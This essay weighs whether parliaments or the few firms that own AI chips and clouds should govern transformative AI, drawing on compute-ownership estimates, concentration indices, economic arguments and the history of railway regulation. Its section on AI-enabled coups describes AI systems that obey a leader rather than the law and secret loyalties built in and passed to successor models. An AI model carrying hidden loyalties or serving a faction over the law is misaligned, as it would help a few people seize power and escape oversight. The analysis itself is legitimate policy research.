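# Who governs transformative AI: broad institutions or the few firms that own most of the infrastructure

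## What the question is and who owns the infrastructure

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governing it means making and enforcing rules for how companies, states and individuals build and use it. One possible source of these rules is broad institutions, such as parliaments, in which the people affected by the rules are represented and can contest and change them. Another is the small number of companies that own most of the infrastructure AI runs on or use it to build the strongest models. Both already make rules, and it is unsettled whose rules will matter most if AI becomes transformative.

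The companies form two partly overlapping groups. Hyperscalers are the companies that own the largest data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, whether or not they own the chips they use. Google is both, while OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers that own very little hardware, and Oracle is a hyperscaler that mostly rents its chips to others. Hyperscalers own the compute that frontier developers need. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, and researchers often measure it in equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia.

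Private governance is when a company writes rules that bind many people and enforces them through contracts, access decisions and technical design. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, finds it wherever a firm's contractual and technical decisions set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can hardly negotiate. For example, a cloud contract clause that forbids some kind of research is legally an agreement between two parties, but it works much like a regulation for a laboratory that has no other provider.

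A government can be a narrow institution. People have several ways to influence a law that a legislature debates, courts can strike down and a later majority can repeal. They may have no way to influence an order from a president or a minister until the next election. American controls on chip exports show how much an executive can decide alone. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the restriction a year later, and in April 2025 added a licence requirement for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, describes these steps. Congress had given the department its authority in an earlier act, but did not need to vote on any of them. A forum post, *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*,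 imagines the extreme case, in which all relevant AI systems obey the direct orders of the US president. The government would then control AI, but fewer people would make the decisions than on many company boards.

### The layers, from machines to services

AI infrastructure is a stack of industries, each depending on the one beneath it. The bottom layer makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the equipment for it.

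Manufacturing is nearly as concentrated. *Who Owns the Future?*, a graphic essay by Visuals for Humans that draws on industry figures for 2024 and 2025, reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes over 90% of advanced chips and SK Hynix of South Korea makes 62% of the specialist memory that AI chips need. These figures are second-hand and ageing. Memory supply can limit a country's output of AI chips. Epoch AI identifies it as the binding constraint on the Chinese designer Huawei, which it expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

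Nvidia leads in chip design, but its share depends on what is counted. Visuals for Humans puts it at 94%, a figure from a survey of graphics processors, which excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. A wider count gives a lower share. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That was roughly two-thirds of the world total of about 20 million.

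The next layer is data centres, where the hyperscalers hold about 70% of the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts industry's share of AI supercomputer capacity at 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2025, with the public sector's share down to below 20%.

More organizations develop AI models than manufacture chips, but only a handful of companies can afford to develop models at the largest scale. Others, such as DeepSeek in China, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which are modestly less capable than the best closed models. The market for AI services seems to have even more participants, since thousands of businesses build products on other companies' models, but many of these products run on the same few clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, and they sell access to OpenAI's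 and Anthropic's models as well as to open-weight ones.

"AI is concentrated" can mean at least three things: that few companies own the chips, that few develop the leading models, or that few supply AI to the public. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* warns that people who argue about concentration often mean different things by it. The paper distinguishes development, which it finds is becoming concentrated; service provision, which is consolidating; and control over what the systems do, which remains diffuse because many users decide what to ask for. Its list doesn't include ownership of the infrastructure, which needs separate treatment because the best-known developers rent theirs from other companies.

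### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for itself. The same source puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

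No company publishes a full inventory of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from the chip sellers' revenue. It converts that revenue into numbers of chips using average prices, then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among the individual buyers using financial analysts' estimates, and sometimes adjusts the result after checking it against reported capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed flat in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

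They also correct for bulk discounts. Hyperscalers reportedly pay 5 to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do, so they get more chips per dollar than the market average. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, the correction factor is (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*). When *h* is one half, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

To add up the computing power of different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory, how fast chips exchange data and software quality, which all affect performance in real work. As Epoch AI acknowledges, it is most accurate for training models and rougher for inference, which means running finished models for users.

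The results are medians of repeated simulations with uncertain inputs. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. The researchers assign a data centre to the technology company that operates it, even where outside investors own a part. They count chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches the chips on. They also lack a full breakdown of owners for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's total. New disclosures can change the estimates substantially. In March 2026, after Amazon released volumes for its Trainium2 chip, Epoch AI (2026) cut its count from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million.

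Other pages give the hyperscalers "over 60%" or "two-thirds" because they predate a smaller correction. Until April 15, 2026, Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once for Oracle and once for unnamed owners in the category "Other". This inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to the changelog of Epoch AI (2026). The five companies hold a little over 14 million, which is about 68% of the old total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20 million. Epoch AI's newsletter still gives the older figures, "about two-thirds", up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024.

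The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI puts the smuggled stock at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Aqib Zakaria's estimate, reported in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is about 2.7 million in total, including imports, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity. By location, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of all the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. None of these adjustments brings China near the American total.

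All of the ownership shares are for the end of 2025, and the stock of chips is growing fast enough to make them outdated. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Google may not keep all of them, since Broadcom had plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

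### Who uses them

Ownership figures count a rented chip under its owner rather than the company using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates chip use by five leading developers at the end of 2025. In the table, SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Source of the chips |
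|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta, and some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

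The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, which puts about 16 million in use, and concludes that the five developers together probably used under half. On that assumption, the later medians give 38%. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%, so the paper's conclusion is not certain.

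The rest goes partly to smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models, and partly to image generation, biology and robotics. A good deal of it is used to rank posts and advertisements. Google and Meta use large models of the same broad family as chatbots to decide what appears in a feed, and by outside estimates, Meta's chips were split about evenly between that work and frontier AI in mid-2025.

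The gap between owning and using computing power may narrow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of world compute and that these growth rates continue. The two companies would then have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. They would still rent most of it unless they started to buy chips on a large scale, which both have reportedly considered.

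### One number for concentration

Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Because the shares are squared, one large firm adds much more to the index than several small firms with the same combined share.

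Suppose that Google holds 25% of AI compute and that the other four hyperscalers split the remaining 46 of their 71 points equally, at 11.5 each. The five then contribute

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154.

The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission class a market as highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800. The actual holdings are less even than the example. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists an estimate for each company, and dividing each by 20 million gives the shares.

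| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| All five | about 14.25 million | 71% | 1,239 |

The uneven split adds about 85 points. Everyone else holds 29% of compute, and if none of them has more than 5%, they add at most 29 × 5 = 145 points. (The cloud company CoreWeave, probably the largest of them, has about 4%.) The whole market therefore scores below 1,400, which is not highly concentrated by the guidelines' threshold.

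That result seems at odds with the 71%, mainly because of how the market is defined. A developer that wants to rent a very large cluster can't rent from every chip owner, since Meta has no cloud business and most of the small owners lack the scale. Counting only Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, and assuming that all their chips are for rent, raises the index to about 2,740, far above the line. That assumption matters because Google puts only about half of its AI compute into its cloud division, and the others don't publish a comparable split. Still, whether the same holdings pass the test can depend on who is looking for a supplier.

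The index also measures each layer of the stack separately. It does not reflect that nearly all these owners depend on TSMC, or that Google designs chips, rents them out, trains its own models and distributes them through its own search engine. Nor does it reflect that Google both rents computing capacity to Anthropic and competes with it. Merger authorities use the index mainly to screen for power over prices, but a firm may gain power over rules through a contract or a technical standard even if its market share is too low to concern them.

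### How ownership can become rule-making

Owning chips gives a company something like authority over other people only when they need the chips and have to accept the company's conditions. It sets these conditions most directly through its terms of access. Marciniak gives the examples of a provider using its terms of service to define what research is permitted, which content is acceptable, how long it keeps data and when it may suspend an account. Someone who uses an AI product may have to follow the rules of the company that sells it, the developer whose model it runs on and the cloud company that hosts the model, even without dealing directly with the last two.

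Prices can also limit access to compute, though less visibly. Where hyperscalers are "essentially the only game in town", they can influence pricing, terms and availability, the analyst Carmi Levy told Network World. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI attributes the rise to tight supply and to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI, so market power is not the obvious cause. Even so, a university group that cannot afford compute is effectively denied it. This also affects oversight, because researchers without industrial quantities of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their strongest systems, as Marciniak points out.

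Technical defaults constrain people even if they have signed no contract. Whoever sets a standard decides which programs work together. A customer that has fitted its data, security procedures and staff's skills to one provider's system can leave in principle, but leaving gets harder every year. Businesses face similar pressure when choosing chips. Matt Kimball of Moor Insights & Strategy, also speaking to Network World, observed that businesses are told from all sides to use Nvidia because the models they want were built on it.

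AI's owners and developers also hold most of the information that anyone trying to regulate it would need. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Limited disclosure also weakens the compute estimates given above. Much of the ownership data comes from remarks on Nvidia's earnings calls, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the figure for Anthropic relies on a memo about Anthropic's capacity that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. A legislature that tied legal duties to a quantity of compute would have to get better numbers from the same companies, or compel them to report.

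In the last step, the state itself becomes dependent. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, borrows the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, which is the capacity to shape the framework within which others act rather than to win a particular argument with them. On this account, a system becomes infrastructure once others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. A ministry that relies on a supplier in this way has to consider its own operations before it fines or bans that supplier. This dependence is hard to escape even for governments that try. "Sovereign AI" projects, meant to give countries outside the United States capacity of their own, still use Nvidia's chips and made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI notes that national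 governments champion these projects but corporations generally own them.

How far along this path things must go depends on whether control can stay diffuse when hardware or models are concentrated. A commenter on *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* argued that it can't, because whoever holds them can cut everyone else off. The reply was that a hosting company depends on its customers for revenue. Amazon has the final say over its servers but gives customers wide discretion over what they run, and the reply added that contracts and law could protect users of an AI system as they protect bank account holders. Owners could cut others off, as the commenter says, but today they mostly have reason not to. Settling the dispute would require knowing how an owner behaves when cutting someone off is worth more than the lost revenue, and whether anyone else could then stop it.

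Large AI companies can bargain with infrastructure owners, but a hospital or a small country usually cannot. OpenAI has spread its business over Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. Under Marciniak's test, which captures this difference, the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available. A provider's size alone therefore does not determine the risk. States can also overrule owners, as they did when export controls halted Nvidia's official shipments to China. Whether rule-making by companies does more harm than good is a separate question.

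### The four questions

The same four questions can be put to a treaty, a statute or a company policy:

1. Who writes the rules?
2. Who checks that they are kept?
3. Who can compel compliance?
4. Who can change the rules, or remove the people who make them?

An ordinary cloud contract shows how the answers can differ. The provider writes the terms and mostly checks for itself whether customers follow them. It can enforce them by suspending an account, while a customer who thinks the provider has broken them must go to court. The provider can also revise the terms, and its shareholders can replace its directors. A customer who objects can leave if there is another provider to move to, but the people who use the customer's product have even less say.

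## The arguments for broad institutions and for leaving the rules to firms

Most people who want parliaments to set the rules for AI still expect companies to supply much of the technical knowledge, and most who would leave the rules to companies still want courts to enforce contracts and punish fraud. The two sides disagree about who should have the final say over how quickly companies build powerful systems, which safeguards they use and who gets access.

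### Risk and consent

The most general argument for broad institutions is that people should have a say in decisions that could seriously harm them. Transformative AI could harm nearly everyone, including people who never use it, yet a company answers mainly to its customers and shareholders, so companies should not make the riskiest decisions alone. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato makes a related argument in *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026). Dominant firms in earlier industrial eras had great economic influence, he argues, but public bodies largely kept the authority to set competition policy and labour standards. He believes the firms that control widely used AI models are now acquiring some of that authority.

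Philosophers call the premise the all-affected principle. Its main difficulty is that, taken literally, it would give everyone in the world a vote on practically everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone. Robert Goodin pointed this out in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. No existing institution comes close to this. The US Congress represents far more people than a company board does, but they are only about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people an AI disaster could reach would still have no say in an American statute.

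Economists can reach a similar conclusion without relying on any principle about voting. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model a few months early would earn a company $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the gain, so waiting is better for society. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If this one is worth $50 billion, its expected loss is only $500 million, so early release is profitable.

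A legislature could narrow this gap without regulating models directly by requiring developers to insure against large damages and letting the insurers set conditions. This would leave most of the detailed rules to private companies. It works less well for damage so large that no insurer could pay for it.

### Why a company might not slow down alone

Competition makes the problem worse. A company that delays a release to test it more thoroughly bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals carry on and the overall danger hardly falls. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, yet none has a good reason to go first. Only a rule that binds them all can then change what they do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, treats races and coordination failures as amplifiers that make every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.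 It cites a 2025 index in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded seven developers on their plans for extreme risks. None scored above a D, although companies claimed they would build human-level AI within the decade.

Low grades don't prove that competition is to blame. Companies might also plan badly because they don't take the risks seriously, and Grey and Segerie list corporate indifference as a separate amplifier. A more serious objection is that governments race too. A parliament that slows its own developers may fear helping a foreign rival, just as a company fears helping a competitor. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The argument therefore supports an agreement between states more directly than it supports a national law. A national law could still help somewhat,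 because most of the leading developers are in one country.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Some researchers worry less about accidents than about who could use AI to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegitimately has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group that controlled the systems would no longer need their cooperation, and could succeed in a coup that would have failed in the past.

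They describe three ways in which this could happen:

1. A head of state or company leader could deploy AI systems that openly obey them rather than the law.
2. Someone inside a developer could build in a secret loyalty, which the systems might pass on when they help to train their successors.
3. A few people could have sole access to the systems that are best at strategy, weapons design or cyberattack.

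The proposed remedies include rules against AI systems assisting a coup, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest capabilities for several independent bodies.

The argument holds only if AI can replace most of the people a coup requires, including those who use physical force, and rivals can't match that AI in time. Critics can reasonably doubt both conditions, since a capable competitor or a loyal army could still resist. But the argument applies to presidents and generals as much as to chief executives, so it supports having many independent overseers but gives no particular reason to transfer control from a company to a government.

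### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone having planned it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
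3. AI could take over much of that work, which would weaken both kinds of influence.
4. These systems affect one another, so a loss in one makes it harder to defend the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping policy and opinion.
5. People could therefore lose influence over all of them, perhaps for good, without any AI system or person having seized control.

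The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for resources. A government that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might resemble a rentier state. People could also lose influence over the economy. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If wages disappeared, most people would also lose their influence as consumers, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

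Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account each loss of influence causes further losses and nobody organises against them. He finds this implausible because, in the history of technology, people have interpreted what was happening to them, formed movements and sometimes changed course. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Likewise, a widespread belief that AI will make workers powerless could provoke political conflict before workers lose their power.

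This makes a smooth decline less likely, but resistance could still fail. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mass protest works partly because police and soldiers may refuse to suppress it. AI could weaken both kinds of leverage, so whether people organise early matters a great deal. The oil comparison also gives some grounds for hope. Norway was already a stable democracy when it began to earn large oil revenues, and it has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even when a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

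Governing AI through broad institutions rather than companies would not guarantee citizens a real say. A parliament could go on meeting and voting while officials relied on AI systems that no member understood, leaving citizens with formal representation but little influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

### Why AI markets may concentrate

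Much of the disagreement turns on whether AI markets will stay competitive, because customers can refuse a company's rules only if they can go elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why concentration could grow. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a low cost each time someone runs it. If training costs *F*, running costs *c* per unit and the developer sells *q* units, its average cost is

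*F*/*q* + *c*.

The more an AI developer sells, the less training adds to its average cost. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. They also report that OpenAI in late 2024 charged $1 for 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, and that this was probably close to its running cost. These figures concern different models, but a developer with both costs that sold 130 million batches of 100,000 tokens would have an average cost of $2 a batch. One that sold ten times as many would have an average cost of $1.10. The larger developer could make a profit charging $1.50, while the smaller one would lose money at any price below $2.

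Fixed costs also limit how many developers a market can support. If customers together pay *M* each year above running costs, and every developer must spend *F* each year to stay at the frontier, at most *M*/*F* developers can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled each year over about 15 years. If *F* tripled each year while *M* only doubled, a market that could support ten developers would support about four after two years. They don't predict this, because better models could make *M* grow as fast as *F*.

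Having more users can add to a leading AI firm's advantage. Customers' requests supply data for training the next model, and customers get used to a product and stop looking at alternatives. Both effects helped search engines and social networks to dominate their markets. The data effect is probably weaker in AI, because user data is not the main source of better models. Korinek and Vipra cite work by Joshua Gans showing that such data can even favour firms that lag behind, if each extra batch adds much less than the one before. Users also gain little directly from other people using the same chatbot. But a developer with the best models can use them to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could pull further and further ahead.

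So far the market for models has become more crowded. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. Three years ago, two developers offered the best available performance at some price. Eight do now, and models typically keep that position for only a few months.

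Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, go further and argue that the warnings about monopoly rest on an outdated picture of the technology. They observe that developers now compete to build the best virtual environments in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most data. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, published on Truth on the Market, a blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, likewise finds little sign of lasting market power after several years of investigations.

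Yet many digital platforms also went through years of entry, low prices and heavy losses before a few firms took over, so we would expect to see today's competition whether or not it lasts. That competition is also mainly confined to models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds concentration within and across several layers of the supply chain, and the OECD reaches a similar conclusion about chips and cloud services. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could squeeze OpenAI while building its own models. OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft, but a small developer would find that much harder to do.

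### What companies may do better

Speed and knowledge are the most practical reasons to let companies write the rules. Developers know more than anyone about what their systems can do, and they can change a safeguard within days. Legislatures often take years to act and get much of their information from the companies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued on NBC's *Meet the Press* in 2023 that nobody outside the industry could yet understand what was possible, so companies should set the first limits.

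AI companies' greater knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't by itself give them the right to decide. Drug companies know more about their products than regulators do, yet they must submit their trial results before they can sell them. AI companies also created some of the knowledge gap themselves. Korinek and Vipra note that most developers shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and that competition then ended the practice. The argument that companies can act faster than governments is harder to answer. A legislature can delegate detailed rules to an agency that works faster, but the agency has fewer direct ties to voters.

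Another defence of private rules is that competition gives companies some discipline without a regulator. A company that treats customers badly will lose them to rivals, and those rivals have an incentive to expose its failures. Goldstein and Salib add that a little market power can be useful because the prospect of high profits encourages innovation. They argue that breaking up or constraining AI companies could raise prices and lower quality in the long run.

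Competition protects customers, however, and not third parties such as someone injured by a cyberattack that another person planned with an AI model. And as in the earlier argument about racing, the more intensely companies compete, the more each one loses by being careful. People who trust competition to keep companies honest therefore have to explain why it won't also make them reckless. Their opponents have a similar problem, since a secure monopolist could slow down without losing ground to rivals, and breaking it up might start the race they fear.

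Even people who want public rules eventually may think it too early to write them. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well, and by the time people do, changing it is difficult and expensive. The OECD brief warns that early action may hamper innovation, while late action may let concentration set in. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that critics of American drug regulation have made a similar complaint since safety reviews became stricter in the 1960s, claiming that patients wait too long for useful medicines.

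Early rules can also protect the companies that already dominate. A compliance programme costing $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% at one that earns $100 million. The investor Marc Andreessen warned of this in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that large AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can but should not get a government-protected cartel. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, since the greatest dangers probably come from the most expensive models. On timing, Narechania and Sitaraman reply in a 2023 draft of their article that important parts of the industry are already stable enough to regulate. Rules for access to chips and clouds need not change every time someone releases a better model.

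Finally, public control could reduce the number of people in charge. Davidson and Hadshar argued in a 2024 essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, that merging the leading American efforts into one would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate power. Several companies can watch and restrain one another, and a government outside them can restrain them all. If the government ran the only project, it would no longer be an outside check. This objection is strong against a single state project but weak against regulation, which can leave many companies in place. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose deliberately spreading authority so that the public, the state and companies can each check the others and the AI systems they use.

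### The railway precedent

Opponents of regulation often predict regulatory capture, in which a public regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. American railways are the classic example. After the Civil War, many farmers had only one railway within reach, and it could charge them high rates, while lines between large cities had to compete. Sending goods to a nearby station sometimes cost more than sending them much further along the same line. Large shippers such as Standard Oil obtained secret rebates, and railways formed pools to divide traffic or revenue and avoid price wars.

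Several states passed laws to limit railroad rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed state lines. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The act required rates to be reasonable and public, banned rebates and pools, and restricted charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory commission, to hear complaints and investigate. The commission was weak at first. The Supreme Court decided in 1897 that it had no power to set rates, and Congress did not give it the power to set maximum rates until 1906.

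Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railway leaders had often wanted federal regulation, which many historians had seen as a public victory over private power. Their pools kept collapsing because members cheated, and they expected a federal commission to steady rates and protect them from hostile state laws. In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission, explaining that it satisfied the public demand for supervision while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. In 1935 Congress extended the commission's authority to trucking, and the commission went on to restrict the entry of new firms that might have taken business from established carriers.

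The economist George Stigler turned such cases into a general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek regulation because the state can give them subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products and fixed prices, which they cannot easily get for themselves. They usually get their way because each company has more at stake than each member of the public. If a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each, hardly any of those people will spend a day fighting it, while each company can afford a team of lobbyists. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

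The history of the railways only partly fits the theory. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that after 1906 the commission refused rate increases so often that railways could not invest enough, which a regulator captured by the railways would be unlikely to do. In 1980 Congress removed many of the controls on railways and trucking, despite opposition from the established trucking companies and their main union, and in 1995 it abolished the commission. Regulators can evidently serve different groups at different times, and legislatures can sometimes undo regulators' mistakes after several decades.

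AI resembles the railways most closely in its infrastructure. Goldstein and Salib note that economists and antitrust scholars who fear an AI monopoly compare the two industries. Building a data centre or training a model, like laying track, requires a huge investment before the first sale. Smaller customers depend on a few suppliers that can charge them different prices, and the regulator depends on those suppliers for information. The OECD warns that large AI firms could unduly influence regulation, much as Stigler's theory predicts.

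The comparison is misleading in other ways. A farmer could not move his land to another railway, but many businesses can switch AI models by changing some software. Railway technology also changed slowly, and a commissioner could measure a rate in cents per ton, but model safety has no comparable measure. McNish (2026) warns that after the deregulation of the 1970s to the 1990s, many people treated natural monopoly as something that exists only in theory. McNish proposes a five-part test for deciding which products still need that kind of regulation, instead of assuming that all or none do.

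A captured AI safety regulator might permit irreversible damage, whereas shippers who paid too much because of a captured commission could recover once the law changed. That is a reason to design the regulator carefully, but leaving the rules to companies gives them much of the same control from the start. Capture adds the force of law, which can keep out competitors in a way that a company's own policy cannot. A regulator that could not license or exclude developers would be less useful to an industry that wanted protection, but it would also have fewer ways to stop a dangerous developer.

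### Whom the public trusts

Survey results don't clearly favor either side. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of the experts). Majorities also had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (59% of the public and 55% of the experts). Even so, 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

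In the spring of 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The wording included safety, which few people oppose, and respondents weren't asked who should write the rules.

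Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States and a separate American sample. A median of 55% trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not, while Americans split almost evenly, with 44% trusting theirs and 47% not. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China. These surveys measure confidence in governments and companies separately. Respondents weren't asked whether they would rather have a parliament, an expert agency or a company write a particular rule, and distrust of one doesn't imply support for another.

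### What each side would have to show

Besides pointing to companies' bad incentives, defenders of broad institutions would have to show that a public body can get the information it needs, act before its rules are out of date, and bind enough developers, including foreign ones, to be effective. They would also need examples of regulators that ruled against powerful companies and enforced the ruling. Finally, they would have to explain what stops the government itself from becoming the small group with unchecked control.

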